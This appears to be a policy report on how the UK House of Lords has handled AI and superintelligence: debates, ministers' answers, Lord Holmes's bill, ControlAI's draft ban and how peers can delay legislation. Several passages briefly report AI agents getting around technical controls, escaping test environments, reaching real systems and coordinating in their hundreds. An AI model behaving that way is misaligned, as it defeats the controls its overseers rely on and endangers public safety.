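Some of these peers are hard to classify. Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term, so she could count as a sixth supporter in principle. Patel first aligned himself with Hunt's remarks on moratoriums but ended by saying that they would not work. Markham objected to a "one-sided" moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. He might accept one that every country obeyed, though he doubted that they all would. Stevenson did not discuss a moratorium as such, but wanted an assurance that ministers would not suppress the technology.

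Even Hunt was cautious, urging the government to consider both safeguards that would let development proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner" and the need for a moratorium and an international agreement. Foster went further and asked ministers to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

Nearly every peer who spoke in the debate thought superintelligence could be very dangerous, but they divided over what to do about it. Markham, for example, described a risk of around 10% as "pretty significant". Lovkush, who was astonished that the debate had happened at all, collected the most substantial quotations in a blog post, *A pause on superintelligent AI*. He praises peers for doing their background reading and for going beyond "surface level lip-service". That is fair as a description of how worried they were, but the quotations are about danger and don't show the disagreement over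 how to respond, so sympathetic readers could easily conclude that the whole House supported a pause.

Support for a prohibition was weaker in Fairfax's debate three weeks earlier. Of the 12 peers who spoke before Leong, Fairfax and Goldsmith wanted a prohibition, Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said, and Clement-Jones had signed an international call for one. Most of the others wanted something different. Baroness Kidron was worried about dependence on American suppliers, and Viscount Camrose wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Baroness Bennett, who suspected that much of the talk about human-level AI was hype, preferred to discuss what would happen to AI services in a power cut.

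Across the two debates, 20 peers from outside the government spoke. Eight supported a moratorium or ban, five were doubtful or opposed, and seven concentrated on other matters. The supporters came from every large group in the House, which helps a campaign that wants to look cross-party. But the proportion of supporters in the whole House is probably lower than eight in 20, because peers who volunteer to speak about superintelligence are likely to be more concerned about it than others, and the campaign had helped some of them prepare.

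According to Hansard, Lloyd spoke for about ten minutes without mentioning the word "moratorium" or using this disagreement to argue against one. She told peers that the government was prepared to take further action on AI and that she could not speculate about legislation. She did not answer Hunt's question either way or give Stevenson the assurance he had sought.

### Did ministers change their answers?

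Before the run of debates began, Lloyd used the same sentence about superintelligence in written answers on 7 November, 12 November and 17 December 2025, acknowledging "considerable debate and uncertainty" but adding that the possibility "must be taken seriously". The first answer is available from UK Parliament. The table traces the government's position after that.

| Date and minister | On the danger | On a new law |
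|---|---|---|
| November and December 2025 (Lloyd) | Possibility "must be taken seriously" | No date for any bill |
| 8 January (Leong) | Advanced AI matters to national security | "Very difficult" to cover everything in one bill |
| 26 January (Lloyd) | Debate continues over whether superintelligence is achievable | No speculation about future sessions |
| 29 January (Lloyd) | AI must stay "secure and controllable" | Prepared to act, but no speculation |
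| 3 February (Leong) | Some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 | Will legislate "where necessary" |
| 4 June (Lloyd) | Anthropic reports a significant advance in AI's cyber capabilities | Regulation at the point of use |
| 16 July | Ministers must be attuned to the risks and opportunities | Will legislate "where we need to" |
| 28 September (Wood) | Advancing capabilities bring "serious risks" | Regulation at the point of use |

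Ministers' descriptions of the danger varied without a steady trend. Lloyd sounded more sceptical in January than she had in writing before Christmas, and eight days later Leong sounded more alarmed than Lloyd had on either occasion. It is more likely that the two ministers were using different briefing notes, or that Berger's question about timing drew out the forecast, than that Hunt's debate, which fell between the two oral answers, had moved the government. Leong had already said in Fairfax's debate that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030.

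The government's answers barely changed. On 29 January, Lloyd told peers that the UK was "committed to a context-based regulatory approach". Eight months later, Wood gave Goldsmith the same commitment in almost the same words, according to UK Parliament. By then Britain had a new prime minister, the technology department had closed, and AI agents had broken out of test environments.

A clearer change had come three weeks before Wood's answer, in a written statement that the government also made in the Lords. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described how AI agents had got around technical controls, reached real systems and coordinated with each other, in one case in their hundreds. Narayan warned that AI could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if its capabilities outran the means of controlling it. No minister had described the risk so strongly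 in the Lords exchanges earlier in the year.

Narayan also announced that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said ministers would consider tightening cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code. These were changes of policy, because they gave officials money and work that they had not had in January. But he proposed no law on how companies develop their models.

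His explanation of the incidents was an odd reason not to change the law. He told Parliament that existing best practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly have prevented" them. If so, some of the most capable organisations in the field knew, or could have known, of suitable precautions and didn't take them. AISI also had an incident and had to tighten its procedures. Peers who want to make precautions compulsory can cite all this as strong evidence.

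In January ministers were still describing superintelligence as a matter of debate. Prime Minister Burnham went further on 30 November, telling MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself, which the AI Security Institute (2026) had raised in its letter, had "come a lot closer in recent months". He wanted governments to agree global guardrails.

That came close to Hunt's request ten months earlier, on 26 January, that ministers start talking to other countries about safety controls on superintelligence. He did not get the moratorium he requested on 29 January, and Fairfax did not get the ban on UK development or the international prohibition he wanted. Ministers adopted the mildest of these requests, the one that required no legislation.

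The timing suggests that the debates did little to change the government's position. On 16 July the minister was still giving much the same answers as in January. The change came after the summer's incidents, and Narayan's statement was explicitly a response to them. Burnham credited AISI, other leaders and the AI companies for the November announcement, according to Byrne. He also reported that organisations had notified the National Cyber Security Centre of more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its own list of gaps in regulation 12 days before he spoke, so the most recent parliamentary pressure came from MPs.

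The debates may still have helped indirectly. Officials who had spent the winter preparing answers about loss of control would have had some of the arguments ready when agents began escaping from test environments. Nobody involved has said this happened, and it would be hard to prove without seeing the advice ministers received.

### The refusal of a regular slot

Peers had to compete for each of these opportunities. In October, Lord Nagaraju suggested a regular question session, which would have changed that. Nine days later, Lord Ponsonby, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied on behalf of the Procedure and Privileges Committee that it had no plans for one, according to UK Parliament.

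The House, not ministers, refused the request. Peers sit on the committee, and Ponsonby said it was always open to proposals from members, so a campaign with about 40 supporters in the Lords could reasonably try again. The committee has a decent argument for refusing, because advocates of action on climate, defence or the health service could all demand their own sessions.

The existing procedures lack regularity. The next exchange in the sequence after 3 February came four months later. Peers who question the same minister every month can ask what has happened since the last session, and the minister has to prepare an answer. Without a fixed session, a minister who promises to keep the House updated can wait until a peer wins another slot.

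A regular session would not by itself let peers question Narayan, who is responsible for AI, because he is an MP and does not answer questions in the Lords chamber. Peers instead question his colleagues in the Lords, who also speak for the government on many other subjects and have little authority to depart from the agreed line.

### Do debates cost a government anything?

Supporters of lobbying the Lords often argue that a debate has effects even when the minister reveals nothing. To brief the minister, officials must find out what the policy is and whether it makes sense, and reporters get a story. Sceptics reply that governments answer thousands of questions every year and treat them as routine.

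There is some evidence that debates create work for the government. Leong promised to go through the record of Fairfax's debate, write to peers about anything he had missed and place a copy in the Library of the House. He also promised to write to Kidron about copyright and the treatment of British AI companies. In June Lloyd also promised to follow up in writing. On 16 July Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, asked which body would be responsible for authorising AI in autonomous weapons. The minister could not remember the name of the relevant defence document and offered to write to him.

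The House of Lords Library prepared a 15-minute briefing for the one-hour debate that Fairfax secured in a side room. Camrose called the briefing very helpful and noted that the Library had found it necessary to include a definition of artificial general intelligence. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also sent peers a briefing, which Baroness Browning and Clement-Jones both used. Because of the debate, peers who had no connection with the campaign received material on AI safety.

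Debates also give peers a chance to persuade each other. Hunt and Tarassenko took up Harding's idea of an ethics commission within three weeks of her first suggesting it. In June at least one more peer said in a speech about AI on the battlefield that her approach was persuasive. The government had still not agreed to the commission, but Harding, a Conservative, was gaining supporters for it in other parts of the House, which could help if the idea ever became an amendment.

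The argument about officials is weaker for written questions. Lloyd's repeated sentence suggests that once a department has settled on a line, it mostly answers further questions on the subject by copying that line. The third answer of late 2025, which UK Parliament also records, went to a peer who had asked for an assessment of the risks of superintelligence. A department can easily answer such a broad request with a stock reply. Tabling ten more like it would create a little clerical work but probably wouldn't lead officials to think any further about the subject.

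The Lords made news in July, when Saran reported on the question about the closure of the technology department. But that story was about money and strategy for science and AI under a new prime minister, and would have interested reporters anyway. Stan's September report on superintelligence came from the letter that MPs and peers sent to Burnham. A letter with more than 70 names and a clear demand is easier to report than an hour-long debate that ends with a minister promising to keep the House informed.

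The three short debates and four oral questions certainly put little burden on the government. Together they took up roughly three and a half hours of the House's time. All three debates were on Thursdays, when the Lords usually sets government bills aside, so they did not delay any legislation. No minister had to resign, find extra money or withdraw a policy because of the debates or questions.

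The debates and questions also took campaigners little effort. A few briefings and some help with speeches produced a public record of ministers declining to say whether they supported a moratorium, or why they had abandoned a manifesto promise. That is a reasonable return, although it is not a change in policy. The record is most valuable to someone who plans to use it, for instance by quoting Lloyd's answer of 4 June when a minister next claims that existing regulators are enough.

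Campaigners could get more from the same procedures by suggesting narrower questions to peers. Ministers talked easily for several minutes about the risks of superintelligence in general, but struggled when peers asked which body was responsible for something or what would happen where no regulator existed. Even precise questions did not always get an answer. When Colville asked about California's law, the reply was about skills training. He could have put the same question in writing the next day and asked for a yes or a no.

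## Private members' bills on AI

Any peer can introduce a bill in the Lords, and several have introduced bills on AI, but none of these has become law. The best known passed the Lords almost unchanged in under six months but went no further, like nearly all private members' bills that start there.

### From the ballot to the Commons

Peers who want to introduce their own bills enter a ballot at the start of each session. The ballot sets the order of the first 25 bills, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024). Entrants must submit a full draft, including every clause and schedule, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Starting in the House of Lords)*. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, has described a looser rule under which peers supply only the titles. Drafting a whole bill is a lot of work for a peer with no staff,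 so a campaign group can help by offering to write one.

A peer who is not drawn in the ballot can still introduce a bill later in the session. But the 25 bills drawn in the ballot go first, and the House debates private members' bills mainly on a small number of Fridays.

A bill that gets a Friday slot usually meets little opposition. Peers rarely vote against one at second reading, and if nobody tables an amendment, the House can skip committee stage. Peers can slow a bill down when they care enough, as when they tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the assisted dying bill, but they seldom bother if they expect the Commons to stop it.

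Getting a bill through the Commons is much harder. An MP has to adopt the bill, which must then pass all the usual stages, according to the Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022). MPs normally spend 13 Fridays a session on private members' bills, and those who won the Commons' own ballot have first claim on the time. At 2.30 pm debate stops, and the clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs haven't reached. If a single MP shouts "Object", the bill has to wait for another Friday. On 11 July 2025, MPs objected to three bills in a row, on hospice funding, the Bank of England's inflation target and the rule of law, and all three were postponed by two months (Hansard, 2025).

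Ministers can therefore block a bill they dislike by having one whip object in the chamber on a Friday afternoon, without arguing against it or winning a vote. The same procedure can help an uncontroversial bill, which can go through "on the nod" if nobody objects.

### How many Lords bills become law

The table combines two official answers published by Parallel Parliament. The figures for the last session cover only part of it.

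| Session | Introduced in the Lords | Reached the Commons | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 34 | Not given | 2 |
| 2015–16 | 48 | Not given | 0 |
| 2016–17 | 51 | 5 | 0 |
| 2017–19 | 74 | 11 | 1 |
| 2019 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019–21 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021–22 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 42 | 7 | 1 |

Four of 420 bills (about 1%) became law. Most of the rest never left the Lords, where only bills that get a slot for debate pass easily. In the six sessions with complete figures, 33 of 338 bills reached the Commons, and two of them became law. The 2019 session lasted less than a month and the pandemic disrupted the next one, but even without those two sessions, only about one bill in six got through the Lords.

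The Institute for Government, a think tank, counts five Lords private members' bills that became law between 2010 and 2024. They dealt with live music in small venues, shares in mutual societies, the expulsion of peers, family courts' powers over female genital mutilation, and the secrecy of the ballot. None created a regulator or challenged an industry.

Private members' bills that reach the Lords from the Commons are far more likely to become law than those that peers introduce. In 2015–16 the Lords received six such bills from MPs and all six became law, while none of the 48 that peers introduced did, according to the House of Lords. Three-quarters of the private members' bills that passed between 2010 and 2024 came from MPs who had won a place in the Commons ballot. Bills that succeed tend to be modest. According to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026), four bills introduced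 by MPs in the 2024–26 session had become law by early January 2026, and two of them were about dogs.

The odds have been better in the past. Seven of the 21 bills that peers introduced in 1996–97 became law, according to the House of Lords' *Public Bill Sessional Statistics for Session 1996-97*. For now, though, a campaigner who wants to pass a law would do better to find an MP near the top of the Commons ballot and ask a friendly peer to take the bill through the Lords afterwards.

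### Lord Holmes's bill, clause by clause

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced the five-page Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023. The table summarises its main clauses as they appear in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*.

| Clause | What it would require |
|---|---|
| 1. AI Authority | Ministers create a body to make regulators take account of AI, find gaps between them, review existing law and monitor risks across the economy |
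| 2. Principles | The authority has regard to safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and to the principle that businesses should test AI thoroughly |
| 3. Sandboxes | The authority works with regulators to let firms try out new products on real customers, on a small scale and with safeguards |
| 4. AI responsible officers | Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI has an officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use |
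| 5. Transparency | Anyone training AI gives the authority a record of other people's data and intellectual property used, and an assurance that they had consent |
| 6. Public engagement | The authority runs a long-term programme to involve the public and consults on how to do it |

Clause 5 would also require warnings and labels on AI products, and make businesses open their systems to independent auditors. The last three clauses define AI, let ministers create offences and fines, and extend the law to the whole UK.

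The authority would have a coordinating role, and existing regulators would keep their responsibilities. Holmes told peers that he did not want a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". The authority would not be very secure, since a minister could dissolve it by regulations after consultation if both Houses approved.

Clause 4 is very broad. The text has no exemption for small firms, so it would cover a café owner who asks ChatGPT to write the menu. Holmes answered that the officer's role need not be a full-time job and that the bill requires burdens to be proportionate, but an exemption would have been clearer.

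Clause 5 of the bill requires informed consent for the use of training data but lets ministers define consent on an opt-out basis, so an artist who said nothing could count as having agreed. The bill may therefore protect the creative industries less than it appears to. Writers and musicians later fought the government over a similar opt-out proposal.

Most of the duties would have taken effect only through regulations that ministers had yet to write. Depending on their enthusiasm, ministers could have built a serious system or met the Act's requirements with very thin rules.

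### How much of it concerns catastrophic risk?

No clause in the bill mentions extinction, loss of control or the most powerful models. The closest provisions are the safety principle, the audits, and the authority's duties to monitor risks and carry out horizon scanning. The bill sets no threshold above which a model needs special treatment, and it gives the state no right to test a model before release and no power to stop anyone training one. An authority with its own auditors could later have taken on such powers, but Parliament would have had to pass another law to grant most of them.

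Holmes had other problems in mind. *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) illustrates the need for the bill with eight people, among them a voter, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a lonely teenager, and a liver patient whose place in the queue depends on an algorithm. The harms it describes can be severe for the person affected, and some were already happening.

The second reading on 22 March 2024 was a chance to broaden the bill. Lord Fairfax warned of extinction and cited a recent statement by Western and Chinese scientists calling for governments to register models above certain levels of computing power or capability. He thought the bill could perhaps be improved but strongly supported it. Baroness Kidron said she had recently hosted Geoffrey Hinton and called his address to parliamentarians "as chilling as it was compelling". Baroness Stowell, who opposed an AI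 authority, complained that "existential sci-fi scenarios" had narrowed the debate about safety, according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024).

A month later, Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment and asked it to drop the committee stage, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. The peers who worried most about advanced AI had an AI bill in front of them and no government majority to beat, but they did not try to add a registration scheme to it. An amendment would probably have had no legal effect, because the bill was unlikely to become law, but it would have put a detailed clause on the record and made the front benches respond to it. ControlAI had not yet begun its briefings, which may partly explain why nobody tabled one.

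### What happened to the bill

Third reading on 10 May 2024 took 13 minutes. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, said that the government did not support the bill and preferred to understand the risks before legislating. Lord Leong, for the Labour opposition, supported its principles and promised that "A Labour Government would urgently introduce binding regulation", according to Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024). The House passed the bill and sent it to the Commons.

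Twelve days later the prime minister called a general election, and the bill fell when the session ended. It would have failed anyway, because ministers opposed it and could have had someone object to it on any Friday. Labour, which had welcomed the bill's principles, won a large majority in July 2024 and could then have taken it over. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, had told peers at second reading that a government takeover was "the only way that it will become law".

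Leong and Camrose then largely swapped positions. As a government whip, Leong told peers in February 2026 that ministers would legislate "where necessary", while Camrose, by then out of office, signed ControlAI's call for binding regulation. AI changed a great deal in those two years, which may explain some of the shift, but Leong's promise from the opposition front bench, made on a bill that could not pass, was a poor guide to his position in government.

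Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025. The ballot had taken place the previous July, so the new version went to the back of the queue. UK Parliament records no stage after first reading, and the bill fell when the session ended in April 2026. Holmes does not appear to have introduced it a third time in the session that began in May. In his debate on 4 June, he asked ministers for a government bill instead.

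Holmes's arguments changed little over the two years. In February 2026 he repeated the case for an authority and statutory principles in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, adding that ministers themselves had said frontier AI might need targeted legislation.

### Two narrower bills

Lord Clement-Jones's bill would require public authorities to assess the impact of computer systems they use to make decisions about people, and to meet transparency standards, according to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*. In one case that suggests why this matters, an algorithm wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error, according to Holmes's report, which cites the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

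The bill appears to have passed the Lords and reached its formal first reading in the Commons before the 2024–26 session ended. It would regulate councils and government departments that use AI, but not the companies that develop the models. It is relevant to a campaign about superintelligence only because it shows that a patient Liberal Democrat can get an AI bill through the Lords under a Labour government.

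Lord Tarassenko's proposal for a statutory AI Security Institute is much closer to the campaigners' concerns. His bill would have had the institute assess the risks of advanced systems before and after release. According to Westminster Brief, he also thought ministers could act on the institute's advice through "Henry VIII powers" if necessary. These let a minister change an Act of Parliament by regulation. They would allow a quick response to a dangerous model, but peers usually dislike them because they leave Parliament little to scrutinise.

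Tarassenko's bill was not drawn in the 2026 ballot. If Parliament's description of the rules is right, he must have submitted a complete draft to enter, so the text should exist. He could introduce the bill late, as Holmes did in 2025, and it would probably get about as far as Holmes's did. The draft may be more useful to him as a source of amendments to other bills.

### Why the ban went to the Commons

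ControlAI took its strongest demand to an MP, Alex Sobel, who introduced the superintelligence bill that the group had drafted on 8 September 2026. He used the ten minute rule, which lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech in the chamber. This route is no better than the Lords for passing legislation, since the Institute for Government counts five successful bills from each between 2010 and 2024. MPs often don't find time for the second reading, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2024).

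The slot was probably chosen for publicity. It comes early in the day's business, when MPs and reporters are around, and the speaker was an elected member of the governing party. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), members often propose such bills to raise awareness.

ControlAI's draft is far more severe than anything peers have proposed. It defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, rather than by a measure of intelligence, as a system that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who developed one deliberately or recklessly could be imprisoned for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

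The draft relies heavily on its rules on "precursors", because it is hard to prove that an unfinished system would one day be able to defeat the army. Precursors include computing power and four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Providers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers, and developers would have to take precautions against improving the four skills. The draft would also ban AI research in which an AI system sets the direction without human approval at each important stage, again with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

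This goes well beyond banning a future system. Activities designed to materially improve a model's hacking ability would count as facilitating superintelligence, although the same ability helps defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. ControlAI would reasonably answer that a ban covering only the finished system would come too late. But an MP who supports a ban on superintelligence has not necessarily agreed to criminalise some of what AI companies already do. The distinction matters in practice because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

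The text also needs work. The clause setting fines for developers who ignore the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which requires ministers to review their own assessment. Government lawyers would correct this quickly, but they would want to rewrite much of the rest.

### The letter, the refusal and 13 November

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government left room for narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to change his mind. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" (quoted in Stan). Sobel had also argued that AI safety must be part of the presidency.

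The request about the G20 fared better than the one about the bill. In November Burnham sought the G20's agreement to his Manchester Compact, though the compact does not ban superintelligence. The letter may have helped, but a new prime minister hosting an international summit might well have wanted to do this anyway, so only evidence from inside Downing Street could show that the letter made a difference.

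The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day, but MPs usually run out of time before they reach such a bill, and somebody objects. The government had already refused to support the bill, and ministers still had no plans for a ban in early December.

Six days after that Friday, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a Backbench Business debate, on a subject chosen by a committee of MPs. Davies reported that he planned to ask for restrictions on superintelligence, binding rules for the most powerful systems and British leadership of international talks through the G20. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate with similar aims for the evening of 26 October. That debate may have been postponed, or a smaller occasion that Lake's supporters didn't count.

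Lake called the November debate the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. MPs had already discussed AI safety outside the chamber on 10 December 2025, in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. The MP who opened that debate thanked two people from PauseAI for their help, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). It took place a month before Fairfax's debate on superintelligence, which was also held in a side room. The Lords has discussed superintelligence more often than the Commons, but the earlier Westminster Hall debate weakens its claim to have been first.

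### Do failed bills become government bills?

Despite the 1% success rate, supporters of private members' bills can reasonably argue that a failed bill can still give ministers a text, or at least an idea, to use later. Clement-Jones called Holmes's bill an "important stake in the ground", according to Parallel Parliament. At second reading, Kidron asked ministers to put the bill's contents into the data bill then before Parliament if they would not accept it whole.

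This does happen. Parliament's list of 646 bills that started in the Lords includes several whose main idea later turned up in government legislation.

| Subject of the Lords bill | Main sponsor | Versions listed | Later government law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that write students' essays | Lord Storey | 2 | Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 |
| An advocate for families after disasters | Lord Wills | 4 | Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 |
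| Sexual images made or shared without consent | Baroness Owen | 1 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
| By-elections for hereditary peers | Lord Grocott | 5 | House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 |

Owen's bill is the most encouraging for anyone working on AI. She introduced it in 2024, it covered sexual deepfakes, and within a year the government had made it an offence to create them. Circumstances helped her. Camrose had mentioned a planned offence of this kind at Holmes's third reading, so ministers from both main parties already accepted that the law should change. Peers were also considering the data bill, which she could try to amend.

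In the other examples, the law that passed matched the original proposal less closely. Wills wanted an advocate who was independent of government, but the 2024 Act left ministers to decide when to appoint one. Grocott's proposal would have let the hereditary peers disappear gradually as they died or retired, whereas the Labour government removed them all at once because its manifesto had promised to. Grocott's bills kept the subject under discussion, but it is hard to say that the Act removing the hereditary peers came from them.

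For each of these successes, many other bills led to no change in the law, so looking only at the successes makes persistence seem more effective than it is. The same list has more than half a dozen bills on the age of criminal responsibility, which is still ten in England.

A Lords bill can occasionally prepare the way for later legislation. In 1965 Lord Arran won the Lords' approval for a bill to decriminalise sex between men, two years before the MP Leo Abse got a similar measure into law. PoliticsHome credits backbench bills with a pivotal role in the liberal reforms of that decade. But the government was sympathetic and found extra time for Abse's bill, and the parties allowed a free vote because they treated the subject as a matter of conscience. The government has not given AI regulation similar support, and the parties have not treated it as a matter of conscience.

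Holmes's bill has not had this kind of influence so far. Its clause on sandboxes most resembles current government plans, since the regulation for growth bill would also allow them. Holmes can't take much credit for that, because he borrowed the idea from financial regulators, who had been running sandboxes since 2016. He also took many of his principles from the Conservative government's white paper. Ministers have kept the part of his programme that companies like and left out the authority, the officers and the audits.

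The successful earlier bills mostly dealt with one problem that ministers already recognised, and a government bill was available to include the solution. ControlAI's ban has neither advantage. Tarassenko's bill has the first, because it concerns a single institution that ministers say they value and would not require them to restrict what any company builds. His bill still needs a government bill broad enough to include its proposals.

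## What the Lords can and cannot force on a government

If ministers introduced a suitable bill, Lord Tarassenko could propose his plans for the AI Security Institute as amendments, and other peers could ask for much more. Peers can delay most government bills for about a year, but it would be much harder for them to make ministers adopt a policy the government had decided against.

### Amending, delaying and rejecting

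Peers can rewrite any part of an ordinary bill and add new clauses that are relevant to it. During ping-pong, a bill normally dies if each House insists on its own position and neither suggests an alternative. To avoid this, one side usually offers a revised wording, called an amendment in lieu, which leads to another round. These rounds deal only with points in dispute, so peers can't use them to raise unrelated ideas.

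How the government can get past the Lords depends on the kind of measure.

| Measure | What peers can do | What the government can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bill that starts in the Commons | Amend it, delay it or vote it down | Have MPs pass it again in the next session |
| Bill that starts in the Lords | Amend it, delay it or vote it down | Start again with a new bill in the Commons |
| Money bill | Hold it for a month | Send it for Royal Assent without the Lords |
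| Bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years | Vote it down for good | Nothing, unless peers change their minds |
| Regulations | Accept or reject them whole | Bring back a revised version |

A government AI bill could start in either House. Technology bills sometimes start in the Lords, as the Data (Use and Access) Bill did in 2024. Starting there would strengthen the peers' position, because ministers who wanted to overrule them would have to reintroduce the bill in the Commons and then wait out the full delay.

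Peers can veto most regulations outright. These are the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Peers have used the veto only a handful of times since 1950. In October 2015 they voted to delay regulations cutting tax credits, and ministers abandoned the cuts a month later. The government responded to the vote by commissioning a review, which recommended removing the veto, but Parliament has kept it.

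This veto is of little use to anyone who wants more regulation. If ministers wrote weak rules on AI safety, peers could not strengthen them, and rejecting them would leave the country with no rules until ministers tried again. The best peers could do is threaten to reject the rules and hope that ministers improve them first.

### How MPs can overrule the Lords

The Parliament Act 1911 replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for two years over three sessions. The 1949 Act cut this to one year over two sessions, according to UK Parliament. To override the Lords, MPs must pass the same bill in two successive sessions, and it must reach the Lords at least a month before each session ends. Peers must also reject it both times. A bill counts as rejected if peers vote it down, run out of time or insist on amendments that MPs refuse, according to the Institute for Government.

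At least a year must pass between the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session and the day MPs pass it in the second session, according to the UK government's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019). The year therefore starts months before the bill reaches the Lords. The final month in the Lords brings the minimum to 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024).

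Governments have used the Parliament Acts only seven times, most recently in 2004 to ban hunting with dogs. On three other occasions, according to UK Parliament, ministers brought a bill back in a second session and peers then agreed to it. The Acts also influence bills on which they are never used, because peers often give way in the first session knowing that MPs can overrule them.

Money bills deal only with tax or public spending. A bill to regulate AI companies would not be one, but it could be affected by a related rule, Commons financial privilege. MPs claim sole control over taxes and spending, so they can reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money, without debating whether it is a good idea. By convention, peers do not then insist on the same amendment, though they can offer a cheaper one. Licensing AI developers would almost certainly raise this problem, because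 the licensing body would need funding.

Under the Salisbury convention, which dates from the Labour government of 1945, peers do not vote down a government bill promised in the governing party's manifesto. They also avoid amendments that would wreck such a bill, but they can still try to improve it. If Labour introduced the AI bill it promised in 2024, the convention would protect the bill from rejection but leave peers free to make it stricter.

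The last restraint is habit. Most peers accept that the elected House should win in the end, and they usually stop insisting on changes after one or two rounds. They held out longer over the Employment Rights Bill, which was still passing between the Houses in December 2025, according to the Hansard Society. Ministers had already given up a manifesto promise to protect workers from unfair dismissal from their first day in a job, and had settled for protection after six months. Peers dropped their last objection on 16 December. They had won a substantial change to a manifesto bill, though with support from business groups and the largest opposition party.

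### A licensing amendment, month by month

In this invented example, the government introduces an AI bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill gives the AI Security Institute a legal footing but puts no new duties on developers. Peers want companies to get a licence before training the most powerful models. Some of their proposed licence conditions come from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, including evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

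| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2027 | MPs give the bill its second reading |
| 30 November 2027 | MPs pass it and send it to the Lords |
| 14 March 2028 | Peers defeat the government at report stage and add licensing |
| 28 March 2028 | MPs remove the clause because of the cost of a new regulator |
| 4 April 2028 | Peers drop the regulator but require developers to let the institute test models before release |
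| 25 April 2028 | MPs reject this too |
| 2 May 2028 | Peers insist on it |
| 11 May 2028 | The session is due to end |

The timetable is slightly quicker than the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's. MPs gave that bill its second reading on 6 January 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*), and it reached the Lords on 17 June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

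Peers could remind ministers that Narayan told MPs in October 2026, “We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies”. Ministers could reply that Britain would lose access to new models under strict rules. They could point to research, cited in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

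By 2 May the government has nine days left to pass the bill. It might concede a clause letting ministers introduce compulsory testing by regulations, after consulting the industry. Peers would probably accept, and the bill would become law on time. Campaigners could fairly call this leverage, because ministers would have taken a power they did not want, but ministers would not have to use it. The AI safety powers they gained in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 were still unused in October 2026.

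Peers might equally back down. The opposition parties may decide they have made their point and tell their members to stop resisting, and the remaining crossbenchers would be too few to win. The bill would then pass without licensing or compulsory testing, and the minister would probably promise to keep the matter under review.

If neither side gives way, the bill falls on 11 May. The government can reintroduce it, but MPs cannot pass it again until 15 June 2028, a year after the original second reading, and the Lords must then have it for a month. Ministers could overrule peers in mid-July, but only by ending the new session after about two months and losing most of their other bills. If they let the session run its normal length, peers could delay the bill until about May 2029.

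Waiting has a further drawback for an AI bill, which could be badly out of date by 2029. The bill would have to return in the form that MPs passed on 30 November 2027, apart from small updates and changes that the Lords had made in the first session. MPs can send the Lords a list of suggested amendments alongside the bill, but peers have never accepted one, according to *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026). A government that wanted workable rules on AI might well prefer to compromise with the Lords in the first session rather than force the bill through in the second.

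### Why peers gain power late in a session

In the example, peers have far more power on 2 May than they would have had the previous autumn, because only nine days of the session remain and ministers must settle quickly or risk losing the bill. In the autumn, with six months left, ministers could have set aside another afternoon in the Commons to respond to each Lords defeat.

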